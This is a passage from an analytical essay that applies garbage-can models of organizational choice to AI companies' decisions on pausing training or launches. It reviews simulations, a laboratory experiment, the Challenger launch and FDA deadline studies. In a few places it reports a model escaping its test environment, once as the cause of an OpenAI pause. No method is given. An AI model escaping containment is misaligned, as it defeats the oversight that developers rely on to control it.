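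Flights also work differently in the rebuild, where most lead to no immediate decision and another flight may follow. Passing an awkward safety question to another committee would therefore often leave a launch review as stuck as before.

### Meeting the same problems again

To measure repeated encounters, Fioretti and Lomi ran a version with 200 agents of each kind, in which opportunities, solutions and problems left after a decision but participants stayed. About 63% of a participant's encounters with problems were with problems the participant had already met. The figure was about 13% for opportunities and 16% for solutions. Nobody had programmed the agents to move together, so this result supports Olsen's position better than his own defence of the original code does.

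It is still weaker than the 1972 image of people and problems chasing each other between meetings. The formula for problems is approximately *F*/(*R* + *F*), where *R* is the number of decisions by resolution and *F* the number of flights. *F* appears because Fioretti and Lomi assume that people stuck in a blocked decision meet once for each flight, and they count each of these meetings as a repeat encounter. A team that spends a month stuck on one security flaw would therefore score highly on this measure even if it never moved to another meeting.

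Together, the three percentages also imply that about nine in ten decisions in that experiment were made by oversight.

### Why the most important opportunities solve least

Fioretti and Lomi see a parallel between the result about important opportunities and real organizations, where people solve problems on the shop floor while top managers decide by oversight. But they attribute the result to the model's hierarchical rules, which let every participant and every problem use the least important opportunities. Most early problem-solving therefore happens there. Once those opportunities are used up, only the important ones remain, and few agents can reach them.

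If a company's board works this way, it solves few safety problems because few reach it, not because of the quality of its members. A later release of the code, described in the Computational Model Library, assigns importance to opportunities differently and fixes several bugs in how multiple agents take part in decisions. The finding about important opportunities would therefore be worth rechecking with the new code.

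### Why oversight dominates

In the rebuild, oversight was the most common kind of decision at every setting that Fioretti and Lomi tried. They explain that three agents are much more likely to meet than four. Oversight needs only a participant, an opportunity and a solution, while resolution also needs a problem and enough ability to solve it.

A small calculation shows how far the balance between oversight and resolution depends on random movement. Suppose a participant, an opportunity and a solution have met. Let *q* be the chance that a problem is also present, and *r* the chance that the people there can then solve it at once. Ignoring flights, a share 1 − *q* of these meetings ends in oversight, a share *qr* ends in resolution, and the rest are blocked. Oversight is more common than resolution whenever *q* < 1/(1 + *r*), which is always true if fewer than half of the meetings include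 a problem.

| Chance that a problem is present (*q*) | Chance of solving it (*r*) | Oversight | Resolution | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 45% |

These values are illustrative, but random movement over a large grid tends to produce something like the first row. Real meetings can be closer to the second, because people often call a meeting when they have a problem. If an AI company holds an emergency meeting because a model has escaped its test environment, *q* is 1 and the meeting can't end in oversight unless the problem first moves elsewhere.

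Fioretti and Lomi regard their result as more robust than the original, since some of the simulated organizations of 1972 did make most of their decisions by resolution. But their result may hold at every setting because of a shared assumption, since agents wander at random in every run with default movement. The rebuild shows that oversight dominates in an organization where people don't go looking for problems, but not how common such organizations are.

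Random movement probably also explains why the two programs produce opposite results on access. Specialized access led to fewer unsolved problems in the 1972 program, but hierarchical and specialized structures generally led to many more in the rebuild. The 1972 program sends a problem with only one permitted choice straight to that choice, whereas the rebuild moves it at random until it lands on a choice it may use. A company with a security committee presumably sends security flaws straight to it, so the older program seems more realistic on this point. In both programs, restricting access makes problems wait longer before they attach to any choice, and this finding is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on one rule of movement.

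### Preferences, and the case for disorder

Participants in both programs have energy or ability but no preference about whether a launch should go ahead. Bendor and Shotts, two of the 2001 critics, tried to fix this in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012) with three models that combine chance with agents who have limited rationality and their own preferences. Behavior over short periods can be quite chaotic, but the models yield testable predictions that depend on how much the agents disagree, what they pay attention to and how often they err. Patterns based on timing arose in one of the models, and only when there was also some order based on the agents' preferences. If that holds more widely, the timing and authority accounts of a pause are less separate than they seem, because a coincidence of dates would affect the decision through the preferences of the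 people it brings together.

*A Simple New Model of Some Garbage Can Processes* gives the example of a committee of three that chooses a policy on two dimensions. At an AI company, these might be the length of a pause and the amount of work it covers. Each member prefers policies closer to a personal ideal, and the three ideals lie at equal distances from the center. With this arrangement, some pair of members can always find a policy that both prefer to the current one, so a majority can replace any policy. If one member misses the meeting, the other two can settle on a compromise between their ideals, and a different absence would produce a different compromise.

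Glynn and colleagues instead treat problems, people and solutions as queues that their model matches at random. This addresses the complaint that the original model was deterministic, and it lets them compare arrangements such as using experts and requiring a supervisor's approval. But by matching at random, they still assume that a problem doesn't attract the people best able to handle it.

None of this shows that garbage-can processes are bad for an organization. *Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice* (Fioretti and Lomi, 2010) modeled agents who can hand difficult problems to colleagues as well as postpone them, and found that this selfish behavior does not necessarily harm the organization. *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process* (Ganz, 2021) modeled a legislature and compared decentralized decisions with those of a benevolent dictator.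 Decentralized decisions with fluid participation produced a useful mix of refining known policies and exploring new ones when the legislators were only modestly polarized and the relation between policies and outcomes was "rugged", meaning roughly that a small change in policy could have a large and unexpected effect.

AI development may well be rugged in this sense. But exploration is valuable because people can learn from a bad result and try something else, and the main argument for pausing is that some bad results might not allow a second try. So Ganz's model supports disorder more when a company is choosing among safety methods than when it is deciding whether to halt a dangerous run.

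Levine, in *In Defense of Institutions as "Garbage Cans"*, defends people who carry a favorite solution from problem to problem. His example, taken from Kingdon, is the campaign for federal money for urban transit, whose advocates first promised that it would reduce traffic, then pollution, then dependence on foreign oil. Levine thinks it is good to have such options available, as long as other people judge the arguments critically and the advocates help carry out their proposals. By this standard, an employee who has wanted a pause for years and finally finds an incident to justify it may be helping the company. Evidence that a remedy came before its problem helps explain how a decision was made but doesn't show whether it was a good one.

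### Whether the streams are independent

All these programs assume something about how problems, solutions, people and meetings come together, and most assume the connection is loose. Mucciaroni doubts this for Kingdon's version of the model, because experts often design a solution for a particular problem, and a solution becomes more attractive as the problem gets worse. His example is US tax reform, which Treasury experts first proposed to make the income tax fairer. Policymakers later took it up for other reasons too, but fairness remained a principal argument.

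The same doubt applies to AI companies. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed a model's escape from its test environment, which looks more like a problem that created its own occasion for a decision than one that came up at a meeting already scheduled. A simulation can show what would happen at a company where incidents and meetings came and went independently, but rerunning it can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is such a company.

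A company's own records could show whether the timing of meetings depends on how serious incidents are. For each incident, the records would need to include how serious it seemed, when staff reported it, when the next meeting with the power to halt work was due, and when such a meeting discussed it. If serious incidents regularly bring meetings forward, the simulations overstate the role of timing. If serious incidents wait as long as minor ones, the assumption of independence is a fair approximation, and the 1972 concern about problems left waiting applies to the incidents that matter most.

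## A laboratory experiment with human groups

A simulation can't show whether people would move between decisions as its agents do. In autumn 2011, Knudsen and colleagues tested this with 64 people in university laboratories in Odense and Venice. Each person sat at a computer and played one participant in a smaller version of the 1972 program.

### The task

The subjects worked in 16 groups of four, and each group played ten runs of ten periods. A run had 8 choices and 16 problems. One choice opened and two problems arrived in each of the first eight periods, the same rates as in the 1972 model.

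Each subject saw eight boxes on a screen, one for each choice. One bar in each box showed how much effort the attached problems required, and another showed how much the group had already put in. The computer moved the problems, while each subject pressed a key in every period to put a fixed amount of effort into one box, without knowing what the other three would do.

Any subject could work on any choice, but the problems had hierarchical access, so some could go to more choices than others. This combination left the subjects something to decide. If each had been tied to a single choice, the experiment would only have repeated the simulation. Giving the problems open access would have made their movements easy to predict.

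The subjects' interests did not conflict. Each received €7 for taking part and a chance of winning another €14. The chance was the number of problems the group solved over its ten runs, divided by 160, so each extra problem solved was worth an average of about 9 cents to each member.

### People beside the program

For comparison, Knudsen and colleagues rebuilt the 1972 program at the same scale. They also ran a version in which the agents picked among the open choices at random. The table gives averages per run.

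| | People | 1972 rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made, out of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Choices made by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |
| Periods a problem spent attached to a choice | 5.58 | 5.61 | 4.85 |
| Periods a choice stayed open | 2.71 | 3.74 | 3.39 |

The people closed choices faster than the agents that followed the 1972 rule, but both closed choices without solving problems at about the same rate. The people also solved slightly more problems, though this difference deserves little weight because they faced the same order of arrivals in every run, while the agents' figure is an average over random orders.

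Groups wasted most of their effort. The published code gives each participant 3 units of effort per period and tests problems that need 8, 10 or 12 units. If the laboratory used these values, a group had 120 units in a run, and the problems it solved accounted for only 20% to 30% of that effort. Much of the rest must have gone into choices that had no problems, lost their problems or never closed.

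The groups didn't improve over the ten runs, although the calendar repeated and they could have learned it. Interviews afterwards suggested that this was because subjects who did badly changed what they were doing, which confused the others, who then changed too.

The number of problems solved in a single run ranged from 0 to 13, even though the calendar was fixed. The difference must have come from where people put their effort. This gives some support to the idea that attendance matters when the problems and dates stay the same. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of dates, because they never varied.

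### How closely people followed the rule

When at least two choices were open, subjects followed the 1972 rule in 57% of their moves, going to the choice nearest to completion. In 34% they went to the choice furthest from completion, which Knudsen and colleagues call "optimism", and in 9% they did neither.

The paper describes this as a success for the theory, which seems generous. With eight choices each open for 2.71 periods in a ten-period run, about two were open at a time. Someone picking at random between two open choices would follow the rule half the time. The paper's unexplained "random benchmark" of 48% may be the same comparison. People favored the nearly finished choice, but perhaps not by much.

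The subjects didn't all move together, as the simulated agents do. Some seemed to settle into a role and keep choosing the easy boxes, or the difficult ones. The share of choices made by flight or oversight hardly changed, so the original finding doesn't seem to require that participants all behave the same way. But the computer still moved the problems by the 1972 rule, so part of the resemblance to the simulation was built in. No experiment of this kind has shown that people carry their worries from meeting to meeting the way the program moves its problems.

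### Chance and crowding

The random agents solved 6.04 problems per run, more than twice as many as the people or the agents that followed the rule. This suggests that the failure came largely from the rule, which sends everyone to the same nearly finished decision. If chance had been the cause, adding more of it should have made the results worse.

A small example, which isn't from the experiment, shows how this happens. Suppose one choice has three hard problems that can't move to another choice and need a total of 30 units of effort. A new choice with no problems opens every period, and any effort closes it. Four people each supply 3 units per period.

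If all four follow the rule, they close an empty choice in every period and never work on the hard one, so after five periods they have made five decisions without solving any problems. If two of them stay with the hard choice, they supply 6 units per period and solve its three problems in period 5, while the other two keep closing the empty choices. If each person chooses by tossing a coin, the group will split this way on average.

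Crowding is not always harmful, since all four could also gather at the hard choice and solve its problems in period 3. Knudsen and colleagues simulated groups with zero to four agents who always sought the hardest choice, and groups with more of these agents solved more problems. Four such agents crowd together as much as four followers of the 1972 rule, but they do so where there is more to solve. This result may depend on the experiment's difficult problems, which need a lot of effort in one place.

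The paper puts more weight on diversity. It compares the task to the El Farol bar problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only if it isn't too full, so a rule fails if everybody follows it. Diversity probably helps, but it can't explain why four identical agents did well at the hardest choice. The evidence for diversity comes mainly from the simulations, since the human groups that departed from the rule more often did not solve more problems.

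Finishing what is nearly finished can even be useful when it is one person's job. *Aspects of Garbage Can Processes* (2025) adds an "expediter" with a separate reserve of energy to the 1972 simulation. Once everyone else has a place to work, the expediter completes the two choices closest to a decision. In some situations, this left fewer problems unsolved.

Another experiment suggests that a little randomness can help people too. In *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), groups of 20 people played a color-coordination game over a network, sometimes with three software bots added. When the bots held central positions and chose at random 10% of the time, 85% of groups finished within the time limit, compared with 67% of groups without bots, according to Northwestern University's *Bad bots do good*. The median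 time fell from 232 seconds to 103. Bots with no randomness, or with 30%, didn't help. The task has no problems that move and no decisions to close, so the experiment supports the general idea but isn't a replication, and it doesn't justify assigning a company's staff at random.

### Staff around an imminent launch

Applying these results to an AI company is an inference that apparently nobody has tested. A launch planned for next week is a decision close to completion. If engineers, security staff and executives all focus on it, they may well solve the safety problems attached to it, but other decisions will get less attention, such as whether to continue training the next model or how closely to monitor the models that staff already use. A danger that belongs to one of these decisions could go unaddressed through several launches, because there is always another launch closer to completion.

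Under the 1972 rule, stronger evidence of danger could drive people away from a decision, because a newly discovered danger adds to the work the decision requires and makes it look further from completion. Real employees are surely less mechanical, and the laboratory subjects often chose the hardest box. But a team with a week left might still prefer a fault it can fix in that time to one that would take three months.

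The distinction between chance and crowding matters because a company can do something about crowding. It could keep a few people on the hardest open safety question, whatever launches are coming up. This fits Knudsen and colleagues' conclusion that success depends on a stable division of strategies among the participants. An outsider with access to staffing records could check whether those people stay on the safety question or move to a launch whenever its date approaches.

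### What the laboratory left out

The experiment tested one of the nine combinations of access and decision structure, with one order of arrivals and only 16 independent groups. No replication appears to have followed. Later work has extended the garbage-can model mainly by simulation. *Data Scientists in the Garbage Cans* adds data scientists and generative AI to the model, and *AI in the Garbage Cans* (Joshi and Chakraborty, 2025) combines a simulation with a qualitative study of three large banks, but neither is a laboratory experiment with human groups.

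The subjects were probably mostly students, and they had little to lose, since an unsolved problem cost them a few cents and harmed nobody. No one in a group had authority over the others, whereas a manager could have sent two people to the hard choice. UC Riverside (2021) describes later research, co-authored by Warglien, on when employees should pick their own tasks. Letting them choose probably works better than having managers assign tasks when employees are highly skilled at a narrow range of tasks, the tasks are independent, and nobody can foresee who will be available. The tasks in a launch are not very independent, since one team's fix can undo another's, so a manager's direction might prevent some of the waste seen in the laboratory.

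The instructions also mention no way for subjects to talk to one another, which might have helped, but only if messages reached everyone. In *Does communication help people coordinate?*, groups of 20 tried to agree on a single answer over a network. Agreement became more likely when people could message the whole group, but not when they could message only their neighbors. By analogy, a company whose teams talk only among themselves might still crowd around the launch.

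The experiment's most serious omission, for understanding a pause, is that subjects could not stop anything. They could only add effort, which could only bring a choice closer to being made. An older pair of experiments, reported in Conlon and Garland's *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993), let people refuse. Business students played an executive deciding whether to spend another million dollars on a development project.

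In one experiment, 226 students were asked how likely they would be to spend money on a project when a competitor was already selling a better product. Their average answer was 58% when the project was 90% complete and 40% when it was 10% complete. Whether the company had already spent $1 million or $9 million made no detectable difference. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, found the same effect of project completion among experienced bank managers, so it isn't limited to students.

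The other 1993 experiment, with 582 students, also varied what students learned about the competitor's product. Those who learned that it was better gave a 54% likelihood of spending the money, compared with 77% for those who learned that it was worse. This 23-point gap is larger than the 13-point gap between projects that were 90% and 10% complete. Bad news about the competitor lowered the likelihood by a similar amount however close the project was to completion.

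These were stated intentions about a commercial failure, not decisions about a dangerous AI model. They still count against the most pessimistic interpretation of the garbage-can experiment. When people had the option to stop, the evidence influenced them more than how close they were to finishing, though being nearly finished still made them more willing to continue.

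## Field studies of agencies, navies and launch decisions

Researchers have looked for garbage-can processes in governments, armed forces and a space program, where a bad decision could end careers or kill people. They studied real decisions, but couldn't change a date or an attendance list to see whether the outcome would have been different.

### Waiting for a window

Kingdon adapted the model to the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). According to Mucciaroni, he conducted panel interviews with more than 240 participants, mainly in transportation and health policy. Panel interviews are repeated over time, so Kingdon could ask people what they were working on before anyone knew which proposals would succeed. He also used case studies and measures of the agenda that didn't come from interviews.

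Kingdon's three streams of problems, proposed solutions and politics run fairly independently. Experts keep refining proposals even when nobody wants them, and elections take place regardless of which proposals are ready. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a short period in which an advocate can join the streams. *Bounded Rationality and Multiple Streams Approaches* (2017), an introduction from the International Public Policy Association, calls these advocates policy entrepreneurs.

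The political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, who extended the theory, lists indicators and "focusing events", such as accidents, among the things that bring a problem to officials' attention. But Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that a problem's importance doesn't guarantee attention. People can also think about the same problem in more than one way, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call "ambiguity" in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Over five decades, for example, people have understood tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a harmful but legal product, a product to regulate, and part of an epidemic. Staff at an AI company could likewise see a model's escape from its test environment as a security bug, an interesting research result or a reason to stop training.

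When an advocate keeps a solution ready, timing matters but the outcome isn't random. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a window opens, and that any window closes at the end of the month. Nobody could predict which month a window would open, but the chance of at least one within two years is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. Someone who started a six-month drafting job when the window opened would miss it.

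Some windows are easier to foresee because they follow a schedule, such as those opened by budgets and expiring laws. Others depend on who holds power, as the one at OpenAI in 2023 depended on a short-lived board majority. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) offers officials four strategies for getting ideas adopted, depending on the problem, the policy and the political context. These strategies can help only if success during a window isn't random.

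Kingdon's findings are good evidence that solutions can exist before the problems they are later attached to, as in the transit campaign Levine describes. They are weaker evidence about companies. No one person controls the federal government's many power centers, but a chief executive who sees an alarming test result can open a window by calling a meeting that afternoon.

### Warships and a missile test

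*Ambiguity and command* (March and Weissinger-Baylon, 1986) is about organized anarchy in the armed forces, which seem poor candidates for it because they have ranks, written procedures and a fairly clear enemy. James March, one of the model's inventors, edited the book with Roger Weissinger-Baylon from presentations at a workshop held at the Naval Postgraduate School in California in January 1984. *Garbage Cans at Sea* (Hughes, 1986) is a chapter on the navy. Another chapter, Metcalf's *Decision making and the Grenada Rescue Operation*, concerns the invasion of Grenada, which Metcalf had commanded three months before the workshop.

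The book is a collection of presentations, so it has no common sample of decisions from which to calculate how often garbage-can processes occur. A commander's account of his own operation is also limited as evidence. *A Simulation of Information Load and Its Affect on Tactical Decision Making* (Hassler, 1983), a thesis that Weissinger-Baylon supervised, applied the garbage-can simulation to naval tactics. This work shows little more than that people who knew the navy well thought the model worth applying.

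*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* draws on observations aboard two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The way crews made decisions changed often, and even men at the lowest levels could make important ones. This resembles fluid participation, but the changes depended on technical complexity, how closely tasks were connected, the possibility of a catastrophe and who was accountable. So a change in who decides doesn't by itself show that the decision-maker was chosen by chance. An AI company, for example, would have a good reason to let the engineer watching a training run stop it.

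In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near-accidents in the US nuclear forces. He compared the view that careful organizations can run dangerous technology safely with the view, which draws partly on the garbage-can model, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually.

One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. When US forces raised their alert level to DEFCON 3, an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test flight planned for later that week. The test site became a wartime base, and crews fitted nuclear warheads to nine other missiles but left the unarmed test vehicle on the Atlas. The Air Force launched the Atlas as planned at 4 a.m. on 26 October, without further orders from political leaders in Washington. In the passage reproduced in Arms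 Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Sagan notes that those leaders were closely following the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba but did not know about the Atlas launch.

The danger was that Soviet intelligence might detect the launch and mistake it for part of an attack. Sagan could not determine whether the Soviets detected it. Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time, which may have made detection less likely. The Air Force announced the flight as routine training, and a Californian newspaper printed the announcement the next day. Some people have since called the launch a deliberate provocation, but nobody took credit for it. Sagan rejected that explanation in an interview with Bowlus in *How Vandenberg Became a ‘One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists’* and called the launch "mindlessness". He found that nobody investigated it afterwards.

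The launch fits the model's account of divided attention, but not its categories. Problem latency requires a problem that people have recognized, and evidently nobody had thought of this one. The Air Force had approved the test before the crisis and carried on by default, without weighing the danger. Rule-following explains this at least as well as chance does, since the crew did what the schedule required. A training run that a company approved in a quiet month could continue through an emergency in the same way if nobody had the job of reconsidering it.

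Officials did eventually delay Vandenberg tests because of international tension, with North Korea in 2013 and with Russia in 2022, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack.

The outcome of another episode from the same crisis may have depended on who was present. Three officers aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo while American ships were forcing them to the surface. According to Arms Control Wonk, one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, voted no, which was enough to prevent the launch. Another officer in his place might have voted yes, but there is no way to check.

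### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to failed seals in a joint of the right booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint to hold in the burning gas. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

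NASA had meant to launch on the 27th but called it off because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) the following night. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon, worried that cold O-rings would seal too slowly, and joined a first conference call with NASA at 5:45 p.m. At that point, Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or later the next day.

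The people on this call understood Thiokol's position differently. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Lovingood suggested including Marshall's director in the next call and alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. Reinartz told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

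The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. The commission listed 34 participants, with 14 at Thiokol in Utah, 15 at Marshall and five at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The list did not include the launch director, Kennedy's director, NASA's head of space flight or Aldrich. All four testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

Thiokol's engineers had prepared about 14 charts, some handwritten, on damage in earlier flights and on ground tests. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist on the seals, argued that a cold ring was like a brick pushed into a crack, while a warm one was like a sponge. The worst leak of soot past a first ring had come on the coldest flight, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). But a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get better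 data since October.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that this would create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and might mean waiting until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so a "no" from Thiokol would still have stopped the launch at that point.

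A Thiokol manager then asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager present, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

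The Online Ethics Center identifies two people who attended the call but said nothing, although Boisjoly had sent them copies of his July 1985 memo to Lund.

### Who had to prove what

Lund attributed his change of mind to a reversal in the burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its managers ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail. He testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly described the same reversal.

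When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof can settle the decision. The same doubtful evidence would stop a launch if managers had to prove it was safe, but allow it if engineers had to prove it was dangerous. The timing test would miss this, because a different burden of proof could have changed the decision even if the evidence, dates and attendance had stayed the same.

Something similar happened with ice on the launch pad the next morning. Rocco Petrone, head of the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had left Florida for California the day before. He told his managers at Kennedy by telephone to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. A NASA engineering director did not take this as a "no-go", and the countdown continued. The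 ice did not cause the accident, and the commission agreed that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous. Still, Petrone might have been blunter in person. The kind of poll that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe protects against such ambiguity only if a qualified answer counts as a "no".

### Vaughan's explanation

The commission blamed failures of communication and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. This explanation is close to the authority account. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She used archived documents and interviews to trace this single case back through years of engineering decisions. In her view, the people involved mostly followed NASA's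 rules, and those rules and the agency's habits led them to a disastrous decision.

Diane Vaughan called the process she saw at NASA the normalization of deviance. Engineers find unexpected damage, analyze it and judge it to be within a safe margin. After the next flight succeeds, they come to treat some damage as normal. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design.

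The commission's findings fit this well. It wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the joint problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. From 1982, NASA classified the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, and Mulloy then waived it for six launches in a row. The booster project also stopped counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion no longer appeared in reports Aldrich would have seen.

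Rules were also a major reason senior officials weren't on the call. Mulloy phoned Aldrich that night about rough seas in the booster recovery area but didn't mention Thiokol's objections. He testified that the seals were a matter for his own level because no launch rule had been broken and no waiver was needed. In the model's terms, the officials' absence resulted from the access structure rather than fluid participation.

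Other features fit a timing account better. Crosswinds moved the launch to a colder morning, and the engineers had only an afternoon to make their case, which affected the evidence they presented. When the commission later compared all the earlier flights, including undamaged ones, it found heat damage on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. This was a much stronger argument than the one on the charts. Most of the evidence for it was already in the files, and somebody might have put it together with another week.

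Vaughan's explanation still accounts for more of what happened. NASA had launched many times with known seal damage, after many different meetings, which is hard to attribute to the timing of one meeting. That timing helps to explain why the argument against launching was so hurried, and perhaps why it failed.

### Cases chosen after the outcome

Most people study the Challenger teleconference because the shuttle was lost, which makes it hard to tell which features of the meeting mattered. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like those about many earlier flight-readiness issues. If so, hard questioning and disagreement also preceded launches that went well.

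Studying only accidents can make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose a head of safety misses 60 of 100 launch reviews, and five of the launches end in accidents. She missed the reviews before three of those five launches and before 57 of the 95 safe ones. Her absence rate is 60% in both groups, so these figures give no reason to link her absence to the accidents. Someone who studied only the accidents might still blame her absence, because she missed most of those reviews.

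Studies of successful policies have the same weakness. Mbau, Vassall and colleagues examined how Kenya set up an advisory panel on health benefits in 2018. After the government had created the panel, they interviewed 20 people and reviewed documents, then sorted the material using Kingdon's streams. This can show how the streams met in one case, but not how often they meet without producing a policy. And because the categories were fixed beforehand, the evidence could hardly have contradicted the theory. Kingdon's repeated interviews were less vulnerable, because he could also follow ideas that were making no progress.

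Hindsight affects witnesses too. William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the commission that he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Under questioning, he agreed that on the morning of the launch he had heard that some at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. He had also seen a signed document recommending the launch, and he passed nothing on. He may have been sincere, but his testimony is poor evidence of what he would have done if he had joined the call.

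A detailed account also makes almost any decision look accidental. If a sequence has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going as it did, the whole sequence had only a 35% chance of occurring. The outcome was more likely than that, because other sequences could also have led to it. Without the crosswinds, the long break or Reinartz's decision to keep the matter at his level, NASA might still have lost a shuttle to the same joint on another cold morning.

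These errors would be hard to avoid in a study of pauses at AI companies. A halted training run or a delayed release can make the news, but a meeting where someone proposed a pause and nobody agreed usually doesn't. Even a complete list of known pauses would lack the cases needed for comparison.

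## Statistical studies of deadlines and decision quality

Drug regulators make hundreds of dated decisions, most of which turn out well, and doctors and manufacturers report what happens to patients afterwards. Researchers can therefore compare drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. The evidence behind each decision still differs somewhat because no two drugs are alike, but this comparison controls for those differences better than a study of a single accident can.

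### Approvals just before a legal deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let the agency collect fees from drug companies, on condition that it finished nine in ten reviews on time. "Priority" drugs, which clearly improved on existing treatments or treated conditions that had no satisfactory treatment, had a six-month deadline. Other drugs had twelve months, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. Missing the targets could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars. But once a drug had missed its deadline, it could no longer help the agency meet its target, so staff had less reason to hurry.

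In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the hazard of approval, roughly the chance that the FDA approves a drug in a given month if it hasn't done so already. For priority drugs with a deadline, the hazard in the sixth month was eight times that in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen almost twelvefold. Before there was a deadline, the hazard was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the surge in approvals moved from month twelve to month ten when the deadline did, so the deadline almost certainly caused the bunching.

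To see whether the bunched decisions were worse, they compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved earlier or later, using 337 drugs approved from 1993 onward. Drugs in the deadline group had 6.9 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, a severe safety warning on the label. If 5% of the other drugs received such a warning, for example, about 15% of the deadline group would. The published standard errors give 95% intervals of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

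Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early and still have the difficult ones left when the deadline arrives. But the comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, which by this reasoning should be the most difficult of all. Carpenter and colleagues also found similar results when they compared the deadline group with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, but acknowledged that hidden differences could remain.

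The harm may come from the terms of approval. Reviewers settle the label, including doses and warnings, near the end of a review, and in a 2003 government survey FDA staff complained of a rush to finish it. A drug can deserve approval and still hurt people because its label omits a dangerous interaction. The evidence that the FDA consulted outside advisers less often near a deadline is weaker, because the result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

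### The regulator's objection

Carpenter had reported a similar link in 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, and FDA officials disputed it. Two of the critics, Clark Nardinelli and Michael Lanthier, later contributed to *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). The study used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onward and on sale before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither outcome was associated with how close to the deadline the FDA had approved the drug.

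Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning. The FDA team said this was because doctors can accept more risk in drugs for serious conditions (quoted in Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*). The team was judging a system run by its own agency, which is a reason for some caution, though it also had access to the agency's records. A bigger problem is that there were only 11 withdrawals. If half the drugs had been deadline approvals, with twice the withdrawal risk of the others, the expected split would be about seven to four, which is hard to tell from an even split. The study is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

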